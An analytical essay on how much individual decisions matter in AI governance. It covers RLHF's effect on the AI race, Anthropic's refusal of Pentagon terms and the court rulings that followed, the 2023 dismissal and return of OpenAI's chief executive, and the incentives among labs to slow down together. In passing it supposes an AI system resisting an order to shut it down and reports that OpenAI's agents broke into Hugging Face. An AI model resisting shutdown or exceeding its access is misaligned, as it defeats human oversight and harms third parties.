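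A dispute about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) depends on this kind of estimate. RLHF trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Paul Christiano worked on it between 2017 and 2020 to help make AI safer. Critics say the research did harm overall, partly by making language models more useful and so speeding up the race. Christiano defends the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that RLHF made little commercial difference at first, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems. He says RLHF became more valuable over time, but it also became increasingly certain that somebody else would have developed it.

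The critics' best reply is that ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, attracted a great deal of investment. In the discussion below Christiano's post, one participant was willing to suppose that ChatGPT had raised total investment in AI by 2–5%, and guessed that this would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. That is a guess, and Christiano is judging his own work. But both sides are arguing about a number of weeks, which is easier to settle than whether RLHF "caused" the AI boom.

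Some writers have imagined the past decade without the people who first warned about superintelligence, and without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. In one such history, language models arrive quietly as dull office software. Companies start spending billions on training them only around 2027, when chips are much better, so progress is slower at first and then faster. Hardly anyone has worked on safety by then. A sceptic answers that the world of 2025 would have looked much the same, with AI perhaps six months to a year behind. Neither story is evidence, but the first gives a reason not to assume that a later arrival would be safer, because better chips can accumulate during a delay.

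### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's agreement

In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The next day the Pentagon said it would cut ties with the company, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal. Judge Rita Lin sets out much of this among the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

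American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting it on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In January, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

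Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that his department had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments such as Hegseth's to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its announcement later that day.

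Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the older of the two laws, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

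In the second case, however, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the label on 25 September by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law's definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, rather than for its opinions. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a supplier openly enforcing its own restrictions.

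On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Did the refusal matter?

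The refusal made hardly any difference to whether the American military got an advanced AI model. The military had Claude for the phase-out period, and it had OpenAI's agreement within hours of breaking with Anthropic. By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Hegseth's remark about other vendors was correct, though it was also a bargaining tactic.

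Even so, Claude was not perfectly replaceable. The Pentagon would not have needed to threaten to force a sale if it had equally good alternatives. On 4 March, after the deal with OpenAI and the day after Hegseth signed the formal label, his under secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Contractors had also built Claude into their own products, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Its officials gave themselves 180 days to remove Claude, which is probably a fair upper estimate of how long they expected the replacement to take.

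It is harder to judge how the refusal affected the terms on which the military uses AI. Anthropic did not give up its own two restrictions, but for most people the terms matter whichever company supplies the AI. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, so we shouldn't rely on his opinion alone. Anthropic's refusal might have helped OpenAI get better terms, because the Pentagon had just lost one supplier and had a strong reason not to lose another. It might also have led to worse terms, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that refused. Drafts of OpenAI's contract from before 24 February would be the best evidence of which effect was larger.

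The practical value of Anthropic's restrictions is also uncertain. They existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. Keeping the two clauses would therefore have changed what the military did only if officials wanted to do something the clauses prohibited but would have obeyed the contract.

The refusal clearly affected the law, because without it Hegseth would have had no reason to label Anthropic and neither court would have had a case to decide. By Wentworth's signs, the refusal looks more like Shannon's work than Newton's. Several companies were selling AI to the Pentagon, and according to Hegseth none of the others had objected to these uses. Another supplier might have refused eventually, but nothing suggests that one was about to.

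The precedent depended on Hegseth's unusually harsh response as much as on Anthropic's refusal. If he had simply cancelled the contract and bought from OpenAI, as Lin said he was free to do, Anthropic would have had little to sue over.

It may also be the opposite of what Anthropic wanted. Lin's ruling should make it harder for officials to punish a supplier for criticising them, but other courts don't have to follow a district court's decision. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over challenges under the 2018 law, so its September ruling governs later cases of that kind unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. Henderson warned that any company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear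 the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A reversal would make the next supplier to refuse safer than Anthropic was, but if the ruling stands, Anthropic's refusal will have made it more dangerous for others to refuse.

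## Does the decision hold once it is made?

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth decided to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. By the end of September one court had ruled that he broke the law and another had upheld the label. A vote or a signature does nothing until other people act on it. Four things have to go right between a formal decision and its effect, and different people can prevent each of them:

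1. The people who receive the decision obey it. Subordinates can refuse, resign or turn to someone else for instructions.
2. Somebody carries it out. Staff can agree to an order and then do little about it, or they may lack the skill, money or equipment to do more. An order to switch off an AI system could also fail because the system resists.
3. The decision survives appeal and revolt. Judges, owners and higher officials can cancel it. Staff, suppliers and customers can't, but they can make it so costly that the deciders cancel it themselves.
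4. It lasts long enough to matter. A successor can drop it, or the same people can change their minds.

Suppose a safety committee orders a one-year pause in training, which must get through four steps to have its full effect. The chances of success at each step are 90%, 80%, 70% and 80%, assuming the earlier steps succeed. The pause then has only about a 40% chance of having its full effect, even though each step is likely to succeed.

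### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back.

Nobody seriously disputes that the directors had the legal power to make the dismissal. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit company in 2019 to attract investors, but the nonprofit's board stayed in control. OpenAI (2023) called the board the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" when it announced the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for a new board and found that the old one had acted within its "broad discretion", according to OpenAI's summary.

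Four of the board's six members made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who lost his seat the same day. If the decision needed a majority of the six, each of the four was pivotal, because one refusal would have left only three in favour.

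Sutskever described the preparations under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, but it wasn't feasible until several directors had left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". At the request of the three independent directors, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email. Sutskever thought that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

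The directors complained about oversight as well as honesty. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern that included resisting the board's oversight. Toner and McCauley had learned from screenshots on social media that ChatGPT existed. At the trial in May 2026, Altman denied being dishonest.

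GeekWire reconstructs the next few days from more than 200 court documents, a partial record because Musk's lawyers selected them to support his case. On Thursday evening the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. She warned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon on Friday that he was fired. By that night Brockman, the head of research and a few others had resigned. McCauley later testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

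The board looked for a way to keep Altman out. That weekend it discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch.

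Meanwhile Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary within hours. On Sunday night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, publicly offered to hire Altman and key members of his team. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they expected to receive. Nadella did not want to hire them, but he thought it would be worse if they joined a competitor.

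On Monday, employees circulated a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Sutskever also signed. The other three directors held out until Tuesday, when they agreed to a new board of D'Angelo, former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and technology executive Bret Taylor, with Taylor as chair.

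Microsoft had no seat on the old board. Its contract let it block "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure, but the reported list doesn't include the choice of chief executive. Even so, Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. Nadella objected to two candidates because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, and neither joined. He testified that the board could have ignored him. Summers's appointment to the board gives that claim some support, since Microsoft's president had called Summers "too risky".

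### What the dismissal changed

| Outcome description | Effect of the dismissal |
|---|---|
| Altman runs OpenAI | Interrupted for four days |
| Altman sits on the board | Interrupted until 2024 |
| Sutskever, McCauley and Toner sit on the board | Ended |
| Microsoft has a place in the boardroom | Began, as an observer without a vote |

The directors failed to replace Altman, but their attempt transformed the board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat. The new board kept Altman, set up a whistleblower hotline, tightened its rules on conflicts of interest and added directors, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested. The dismissal probably made Altman harder to remove, because most of the people who had wanted him out no longer had a vote.

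Some of these changes might have happened anyway. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI, and Sutskever testified that at one point he had supported asking her to leave the board. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start another company. He said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, so we can't tell whether he would have stayed if the dismissal hadn't happened.

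Musk's lawsuit was a second attempt to remove Altman. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

### Did the board ever have leverage?

Perhaps OpenAI's board never had the power to make its decision last. It had legal authority over the company's name, contracts and bank accounts, but it couldn't make anyone come to work. The staff had skills that every competitor wanted, and they expected shares worth billions. Microsoft had a reason to keep them together and the money to do it. If so, any board that dismissed Altman would have met much the same revolt. Researchers began to resign on Friday night, two days before Nadella's public offer, which gives this reading some support.

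WilmerHale's findings suggest instead that the board had leverage and used it badly. The directors acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying the people whose support they needed, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman answer their concerns. They didn't expect the dismissal to destabilise the company. Sutskever now calls the process "rushed" and blames the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Much of his memo relied on what Murati had told him, and he didn't speak to any of the other people it named as possible witnesses. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason for the dismissal.

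The strongest evidence for this second reading is that the two executives who had supplied most of the case against Altman both later asked for him back. They seem to have done so out of fear for the company rather than renewed trust in him. Observer reports that Sutskever called his reversal a "Hail Mary" and thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. Murati believed it was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes Toner's testimony that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." If both executives had told the staff on Friday afternoon why they wanted Altman gone, the weekend might have gone differently.

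Secrecy helped OpenAI's board remove Altman, but it also made the decision less likely to hold. The board could hardly have sought support beforehand without losing the advantage of surprise. Recruiting Microsoft and a dozen senior managers would have taken weeks, and one of them would probably have told Altman. He could then have lobbied the four directors, and he needed to win over only one of them to block his removal.

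The board had much more leverage over who ran OpenAI than over who led its researchers. The directors, not a court or shareholders, reversed Altman's dismissal, and they could have refused. When executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. If the directors had held out, they would have kept Altman from running OpenAI, but he might then have led most of the same people at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above him.

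We don't know how many of the 747 OpenAI employees who signed the letter would have resigned. Signing is much easier than resigning, especially for someone who expects the letter to work. The dismissal seems to have failed mainly because the directors made several avoidable mistakes, but a well-run dismissal might have failed too. Sutskever had helped to found the company and still badly misjudged its staff, so outsiders should be wary of saying what the staff would have accepted.

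### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

People often credit Stanislav Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, although he had no authority to launch a missile or to forbid a launch. In September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre when the early-warning satellites reported an American missile attack. He judged the alarm false and told his superiors so, a decision that NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says "may have saved the world". Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm.

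Pavel Podvig, a researcher who studies Russia's nuclear forces, doubts this version on his site, Russian Nuclear Forces (2022). The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov couldn't have kept it from his superiors. At least three levels of command stood above him:

- The command centre of the early-warning army could compare the satellite alarm with other information.
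- The Air Defence Forces, then a separate service, had their own command centre and could assess it again.
- The General Staff, together with the political leaders, would have decided what to do.

According to Podvig, even the General Staff would not have launched missiles because of an alarm. The Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. During the 1980s it was working towards being able to launch during an attack, but that plan also required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil first. An alarm could at most have produced a preliminary command, which would have removed one obstacle to war without starting one. Chatham House describes this command as unlocking the chain of command so that it was ready for a launch order.

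Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, took the opposite view. The encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* quotes him as saying that Soviet leaders, told that an attack was under way and given a couple of minutes to decide, "would make a decision to retaliate." Podvig's view is more persuasive because he supports it with a description of how Soviet forces worked, although we can't be sure from procedures what frightened people would have done.

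The false alarm is well documented. Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account, a semi-official Russian history mentions the episode (placing it in July), and the defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's designer. Nobody can document how Petrov's superiors would have responded if he had confirmed the attack. Podvig is certain that someone would have recognised the mistake, yet he also writes that we "simply don't know what would have happened" if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or kept silent.

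To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the three levels had a 90% chance of spotting a false alarm that Petrov had confirmed. If they judged independently, one such alarm in 1,000 would get past them all. If the upper two trusted the first, one in ten would. Suppose also that the leaders had either a 1% chance of launching on an alarm that reached them unchallenged, which is closer to Podvig's view, or an 80% chance, which is closer to Blair's. Depending on these assumptions, the chance that a confirmed false alarm would lead to war ranges from 0.001% to 8%.

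Even at the lowest of these figures, Petrov had a lot of leverage because so much was at stake. If the war would have killed 100 million people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. Petrov did not know how his superiors would react either, so he had good reason to act as though his report mattered. It's reasonable to admire him for that without accepting as fact that he saved the world.

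### Later checks and later vetoes

If Petrov had wrongly confirmed the alarm as real, several people could still have caught the mistake. When OpenAI's directors fired Altman, several groups could still get that decision reversed. A decider has less leverage when more people can act after the decision, and this applies to both cases whether or not the directors were right.

When other people can reverse a decision, it has less effect on the outcome, whether it was right or wrong. Suppose a safety officer at an AI company has to approve a model before its release. If she approves a dangerous model, and three later reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of stopping it, the model is released only one time in eight. If she correctly refuses, and three executives each have an independent 50% chance of overruling her, her refusal also survives only one time in eight.

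The company could keep the reviewers and take away the executives' power to overrule her. That would protect the public from dangerous releases, but if she refused a safe and useful model, nobody could correct her. People who think the OpenAI board was wrong to dismiss Altman can see the staff revolt as a successful check. WilmerHale concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which is consistent with the board having been either right or wrong to dismiss him.

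It helps to ask who can act next, rather than who ranks highest. OpenAI's board had final legal authority over the chief executive's position, but 770 employees and a large investor acted after the board did.

A refusal also has to last longer than an approval. If someone has a 10% chance each month of overturning the safety officer's refusal, the refusal has about a 28% chance of lasting a year. Her approval only has to last until the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can then copy them.

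### When a decision becomes hard to reverse

Some acts are physically irreversible. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight or delete every copy of a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

More often, people can reverse a decision but can't recover everything they gave up for it. GeekWire reports that Nadella testified that investing in OpenAI was a "one-way door" because Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. The two companies have since renegotiated much of the deal, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive. But Microsoft's own researchers can't get back the computing power they went without.

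A decision also becomes harder to reverse once people have rearranged their lives around it. Altman could return after four days because nearly everyone was still at OpenAI. In his message to the company, which OpenAI published, he wrote that "we didn't lose a single employee". If the directors had held out for six months, and several hundred researchers had moved to Microsoft and begun new projects, rehiring him would have restored very little of the company.

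A decision is reversed only if someone has both the power and a reason to reverse it. The opponents of Altman's dismissal had plenty of both. His reinstatement had the support of the staff and Microsoft, and three of the four people who might have wanted to reverse it had left the board. The reinstatement was still in force in May 2026.

Whether a pause in AI development lasts may depend most on what happens to the staff and equipment. A company that stops a training run but keeps its chips, engineers and plans can start again the next day. If it has given up its chips and its engineers have taken other jobs, a new chief executive who wants to restart might need a year.

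## What a group can change when no member can alone

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI could soon accelerate AI research so much that no one could control the results, but wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reports 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

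The signatories were in effect claiming that one company would change little by slowing down, but that all of them together would change a lot. Both claims can be true, though they can sound like an excuse because it isn't obvious how contributions that are each close to nothing could add up to much.

Suppose only Aster, Beacon and a third imaginary company, Corvid, can build a dangerous system. If all three continue for the next year, the risk of disaster is 20%. The first two companies to stop each reduce the risk by only one percentage point, because at least one company is still building the system. If the third stops too, the risk drops to 5%. A company gains 10 units by continuing for the year, and it would lose 100 in a disaster.

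| How many of the other two stop | Risk if Aster continues | Risk if Aster stops | Aster's expected payoff if it continues | Aster's expected payoff if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% | −10 | −19 |
| One | 19% | 18% | −9 | −18 |
| Both | 18% | 5% | −8 | −5 |

Aster's chief executive is right that stopping alone would only cut the risk from 20% to 19% and would leave her company much worse off. But if all the companies stopped together, the risk would fall to 5% and every company would be better off, at −5 instead of −10.

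Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. The companies in the table are in a slightly better position. Aster prefers to stop once both rivals have stopped, so it only needs to be confident that they will. Game theorists call this an assurance game. But if the last company still running earned 20 units instead of 10, because it won the others' customers, Aster would get 2 by continuing after the others had stopped, and the situation would be a true prisoner's dilemma. Confidence in the others would no longer be enough, because Aster would prefer to keep going even if they stopped.

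### Is it wrong to continue?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the chief executive's excuse in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. In the first raid, each bandit takes a different villager's bowl. In the second, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but none of them would notice what any one bandit took. Glover thought it absurd to excuse the second raid. He proposed counting a harm too small to notice as a fraction of a noticeable one, so that each bandit does each of the 100 villagers a hundredth of the harm of losing lunch.

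This deals with small contributions that add up, but not with a scientist who takes a weapons research job that someone equally good would otherwise have taken. Glover accepted that the excuse could sometimes work in cases like this, but warned that people who use it tend to forget side effects, such as the example they set for others.

Derek Parfit went further in the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, neither made a difference but together they killed him. To avoid blaming bystanders, Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For the drop in risk from 20% to 5%, that group is all three companies. Besides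 assigning blame, a campaigner can use this rule to work out whom to persuade. If a fourth company abroad would build the system regardless, the group has to include it.

Other philosophers, including Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan, think that we don't need to consider sets of acts if we take small chances seriously. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most people who buy a chicken have no effect on his orders, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know how close he is to reordering should therefore expect her purchase to add one chicken to his orders. On this view, acts should be judged by the difference they make in expectation. If Aster's chief executive thinks there is a 10% chance that both rivals will stop, and a 90% chance that at least one won't, then stopping lowers the risk by an expected 0.1 × 13 + 0.9 × 1, or 2.2 percentage points.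 If the disaster would kill 100 million people, the single point that she dismissed as "little" amounts to a million expected deaths, and stopping would prevent 2.2 million in expectation.

This is a strong reply, but it depends on each person having a reasonable chance of changing the outcome. If the butcher throws away a few unsold chickens every week, one purchase may have much less than a 1 in 25 chance of changing his order. It is also hard to believe that the American government would have treated a letter with 1,223 signatures differently from one with 1,224.

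Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a voter who thinks of her vote as real progress towards electing Hillary Clinton, without imagining that it will decide the election. Nefsky thinks the voter is right about something important. In a 2017 article, *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*, she argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making the difference, as long as it isn't superfluous. Roughly, an act isn't superfluous if the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. By this standard, an engineer who signed the letter while it might still have failed for lack of signatures was helping, but someone who signed after the government had agreed to everything in it would not have been.

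Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, replies that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that any reason we have to act when we can't make a difference isn't the one she identifies. It is hard to see the point of helping if the result will be the same either way. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, sets a stricter condition, that people have to contribute only if the joint effort has a good enough prospect of success and they can raise its chances enough. For Aster, this suggests that the chief executive's first duty is to help organise a joint stop, which she might achieve, rather than to stop alone.

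### How a belief in being replaceable can make itself true

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people behave when they can tell themselves that their choice won't matter. They asked 124 people, each deciding alone, to choose between receiving €10 and having a healthy mouse gassed, or receiving nothing and letting it live. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Anyone in a group who chose killing got €10 whatever the others did, but if even one person chose it, all eight mice died. (The mice were left over from breeding for research, and laboratories would normally have gassed them all, so the experiment saved many of them.)

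Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% chose to kill. In the groups 58.6% did, and every group lost all its mice. Those losses are not very surprising, because even if people in groups had chosen exactly as they did alone, all eight members would have chosen to spare the mice less than 1% of the time (0.54⁸ ≈ 0.007). The rise of nearly 13 percentage points is more revealing, since people in groups chose to kill more often even though their choice could kill eight mice instead of one.

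People who thought the rest of their group would probably spare the mice were much less likely to kill. In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2017) report that of the 17 people who guessed that nobody else in their group would choose killing, only one chose it. A second experiment provides some evidence that the killers didn't make up their pessimism afterwards as an excuse. It used donations to a children's cancer charity instead of mice, and uninvolved observers were about as pessimistic as the participants.

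In the second experiment, 39.7% of people deciding alone kept €10 for themselves instead of giving €15 to the charity. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation of €120, 58.3% kept the money. The groups then learned that their donation was lost and chose again. The selfish share rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone. When group members chose one after another, nearly everyone took the money once somebody before them had.

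Falk and colleagues explain this with a rule. Let *c* be how much a person minds the death of eight mice, as a multiple of how much she values €10, and let *p* be her estimate of the chance that the other seven people will all spare the mice. She chooses to kill if *pc* is 1 or less. Someone with a *c* of 4 spares the mice if she thinks she has a 50% chance of being pivotal, because 0.5 × 4 is 2, which is more than 1. If she thinks the chance is 10%, she takes the money, because 0.1 × 4 is 0.4.

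A few people would kill even if they were certain of being pivotal. Others expect this, lower their own *p* and join them, which gives everyone else a reason to lower *p* again. Falk and colleagues estimate that only about 9% of their participants would have killed eight mice if deciding alone. If everyone in the groups had chosen as they would have alone, about 47% of the groups would have spared their mice, but none did. The 9% comes from a statistical model, so we shouldn't rely on the exact figure, but it suggests that "someone else will do it anyway" was true in many of these groups because people believed it.

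The three AI companies could fall into the same trap. In the table, Aster gains 3 units by stopping if both rivals stop, and loses 9 if either continues, so it does better by stopping only if it is more than 75% sure that both will stop. If each of the three chief executives is 60% sure that both rivals will stop, all three companies continue, and each can point to the other two as proof that stopping would have been futile. If each is 90% sure, all three companies stop, even though the technology, the money and the danger are the same as before. An executive who announces that rivals will never slow down may sincerely believe it and still make them less likely to slow down.

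About 18% of the participants who were certain they weren't pivotal spared the mice anyway, so some people don't reason this way. Heads of companies, unlike the participants, can also talk to one another and make promises.

### "We stop if the others do"

Suppose Beacon and Corvid have each promised to stop on 1 March if all three companies make the same promise by 1 February. If Aster refuses, all three continue and the risk stays at 20%. If Aster signs, all three stop and the risk falls to 5%. Signing therefore lowers the risk by 15 percentage points, whereas stopping alone would lower it by one. The same is true for Beacon and Corvid, so the agreement gives each company leverage it didn't have before. (The Shapley value would give each a third of the credit, but that wouldn't persuade any of them to sign.) Signing also carries little risk for a company, because it has to stop only if the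 others do.

The dates are important because, if each company only promises to stop once the others have stopped, they can all keep their promises without ever stopping.

OpenAI's employees used a conditional threat to get Altman reinstated in November 2023. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that AI researchers have this kind of power because so few people can do their jobs. One employee probably can't stop the release of a model, and others will replace anyone who resigns in protest, but employees acting together could demand a great deal. The people who signed the July letter made no such threat and committed themselves to nothing, which presumably made it easier to sign.

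A promise isn't enough in the prisoner's dilemma version, where the last company running earns 20 units. Aster would do best to sign and then secretly carry on, for a payoff of 2 instead of −5. Verification can remove this incentive, because the others can restart when they catch Aster. Suppose profits and risks build up evenly over the year, and the others catch Aster after a fraction *d* of it. Aster gets 2*d* while it is cheating alone, then −10(1 − *d*) once everyone is racing again. The total is better than −5 only if *d* is more than 5/12, so Aster gains nothing by cheating if inspectors can detect it within five months. Inspectors would have less time if a few months of secret work gave Aster a lasting lead.

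Companies may find it easier to agree on a trigger before anyone knows which of them it will affect. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have developers pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But people who agree on that can still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough.

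Agreements like these can fail for several other reasons. If everyone has to sign, any company can block the deal. If the others go ahead without the holdout, they may be as replaceable together as one company was alone. Amodei conceded in September that American companies can't safely slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects.

Competition law is another obstacle because it may prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, mentioned this problem, and Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination will need government support. In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate anyway, but their letter, on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), doesn't protect anyone from federal competition law.

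A slowdown is also much harder to verify than a stop. An inspector can see whether a company is training a large model, but to check that the company is working at 70% of its normal speed, she would have to know how fast it would otherwise have gone.

### What has changed since July 2026

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the July letter's signatories wanted the ability to slow down later. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, and the letter hasn't slowed anyone down. Its main effect was probably on what people in the industry believed about one another. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely, according to Mowshowitz. But a count on the evening of 28 July found that only about 10% of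 Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

The wording also limits what others can infer from a signature. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because it attracted more signatures. It also means two signers may want a slowdown in very different circumstances.

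On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown in three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, publicly supported Amodei within nine hours. Musk's support was surprising because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown and hardly anyone from his company had signed the July letter.

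Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others, and by November it was working with embedded evaluators. That step is the most useful of the three to take alone, because a company that lets inspectors in gives its rivals a reason to believe its later promises. The other two steps require agreements that nobody has yet made.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who objected that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the companies.

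Amodei had already accepted much of the first objection by limiting the slowdown to America's lead. The dare is a weaker argument, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still have good reason not to go first. But a company that only wanted rules to hamper its rivals would make the same speeches, so taking a step alone that puts it at a disadvantage is better evidence of sincerity. Companies can take such steps. Altman said that OpenAI had to pause its own training after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei disclosed a delay in training at the end of November. Sacks had asked for that sort of step, though his dare may not have prompted it.

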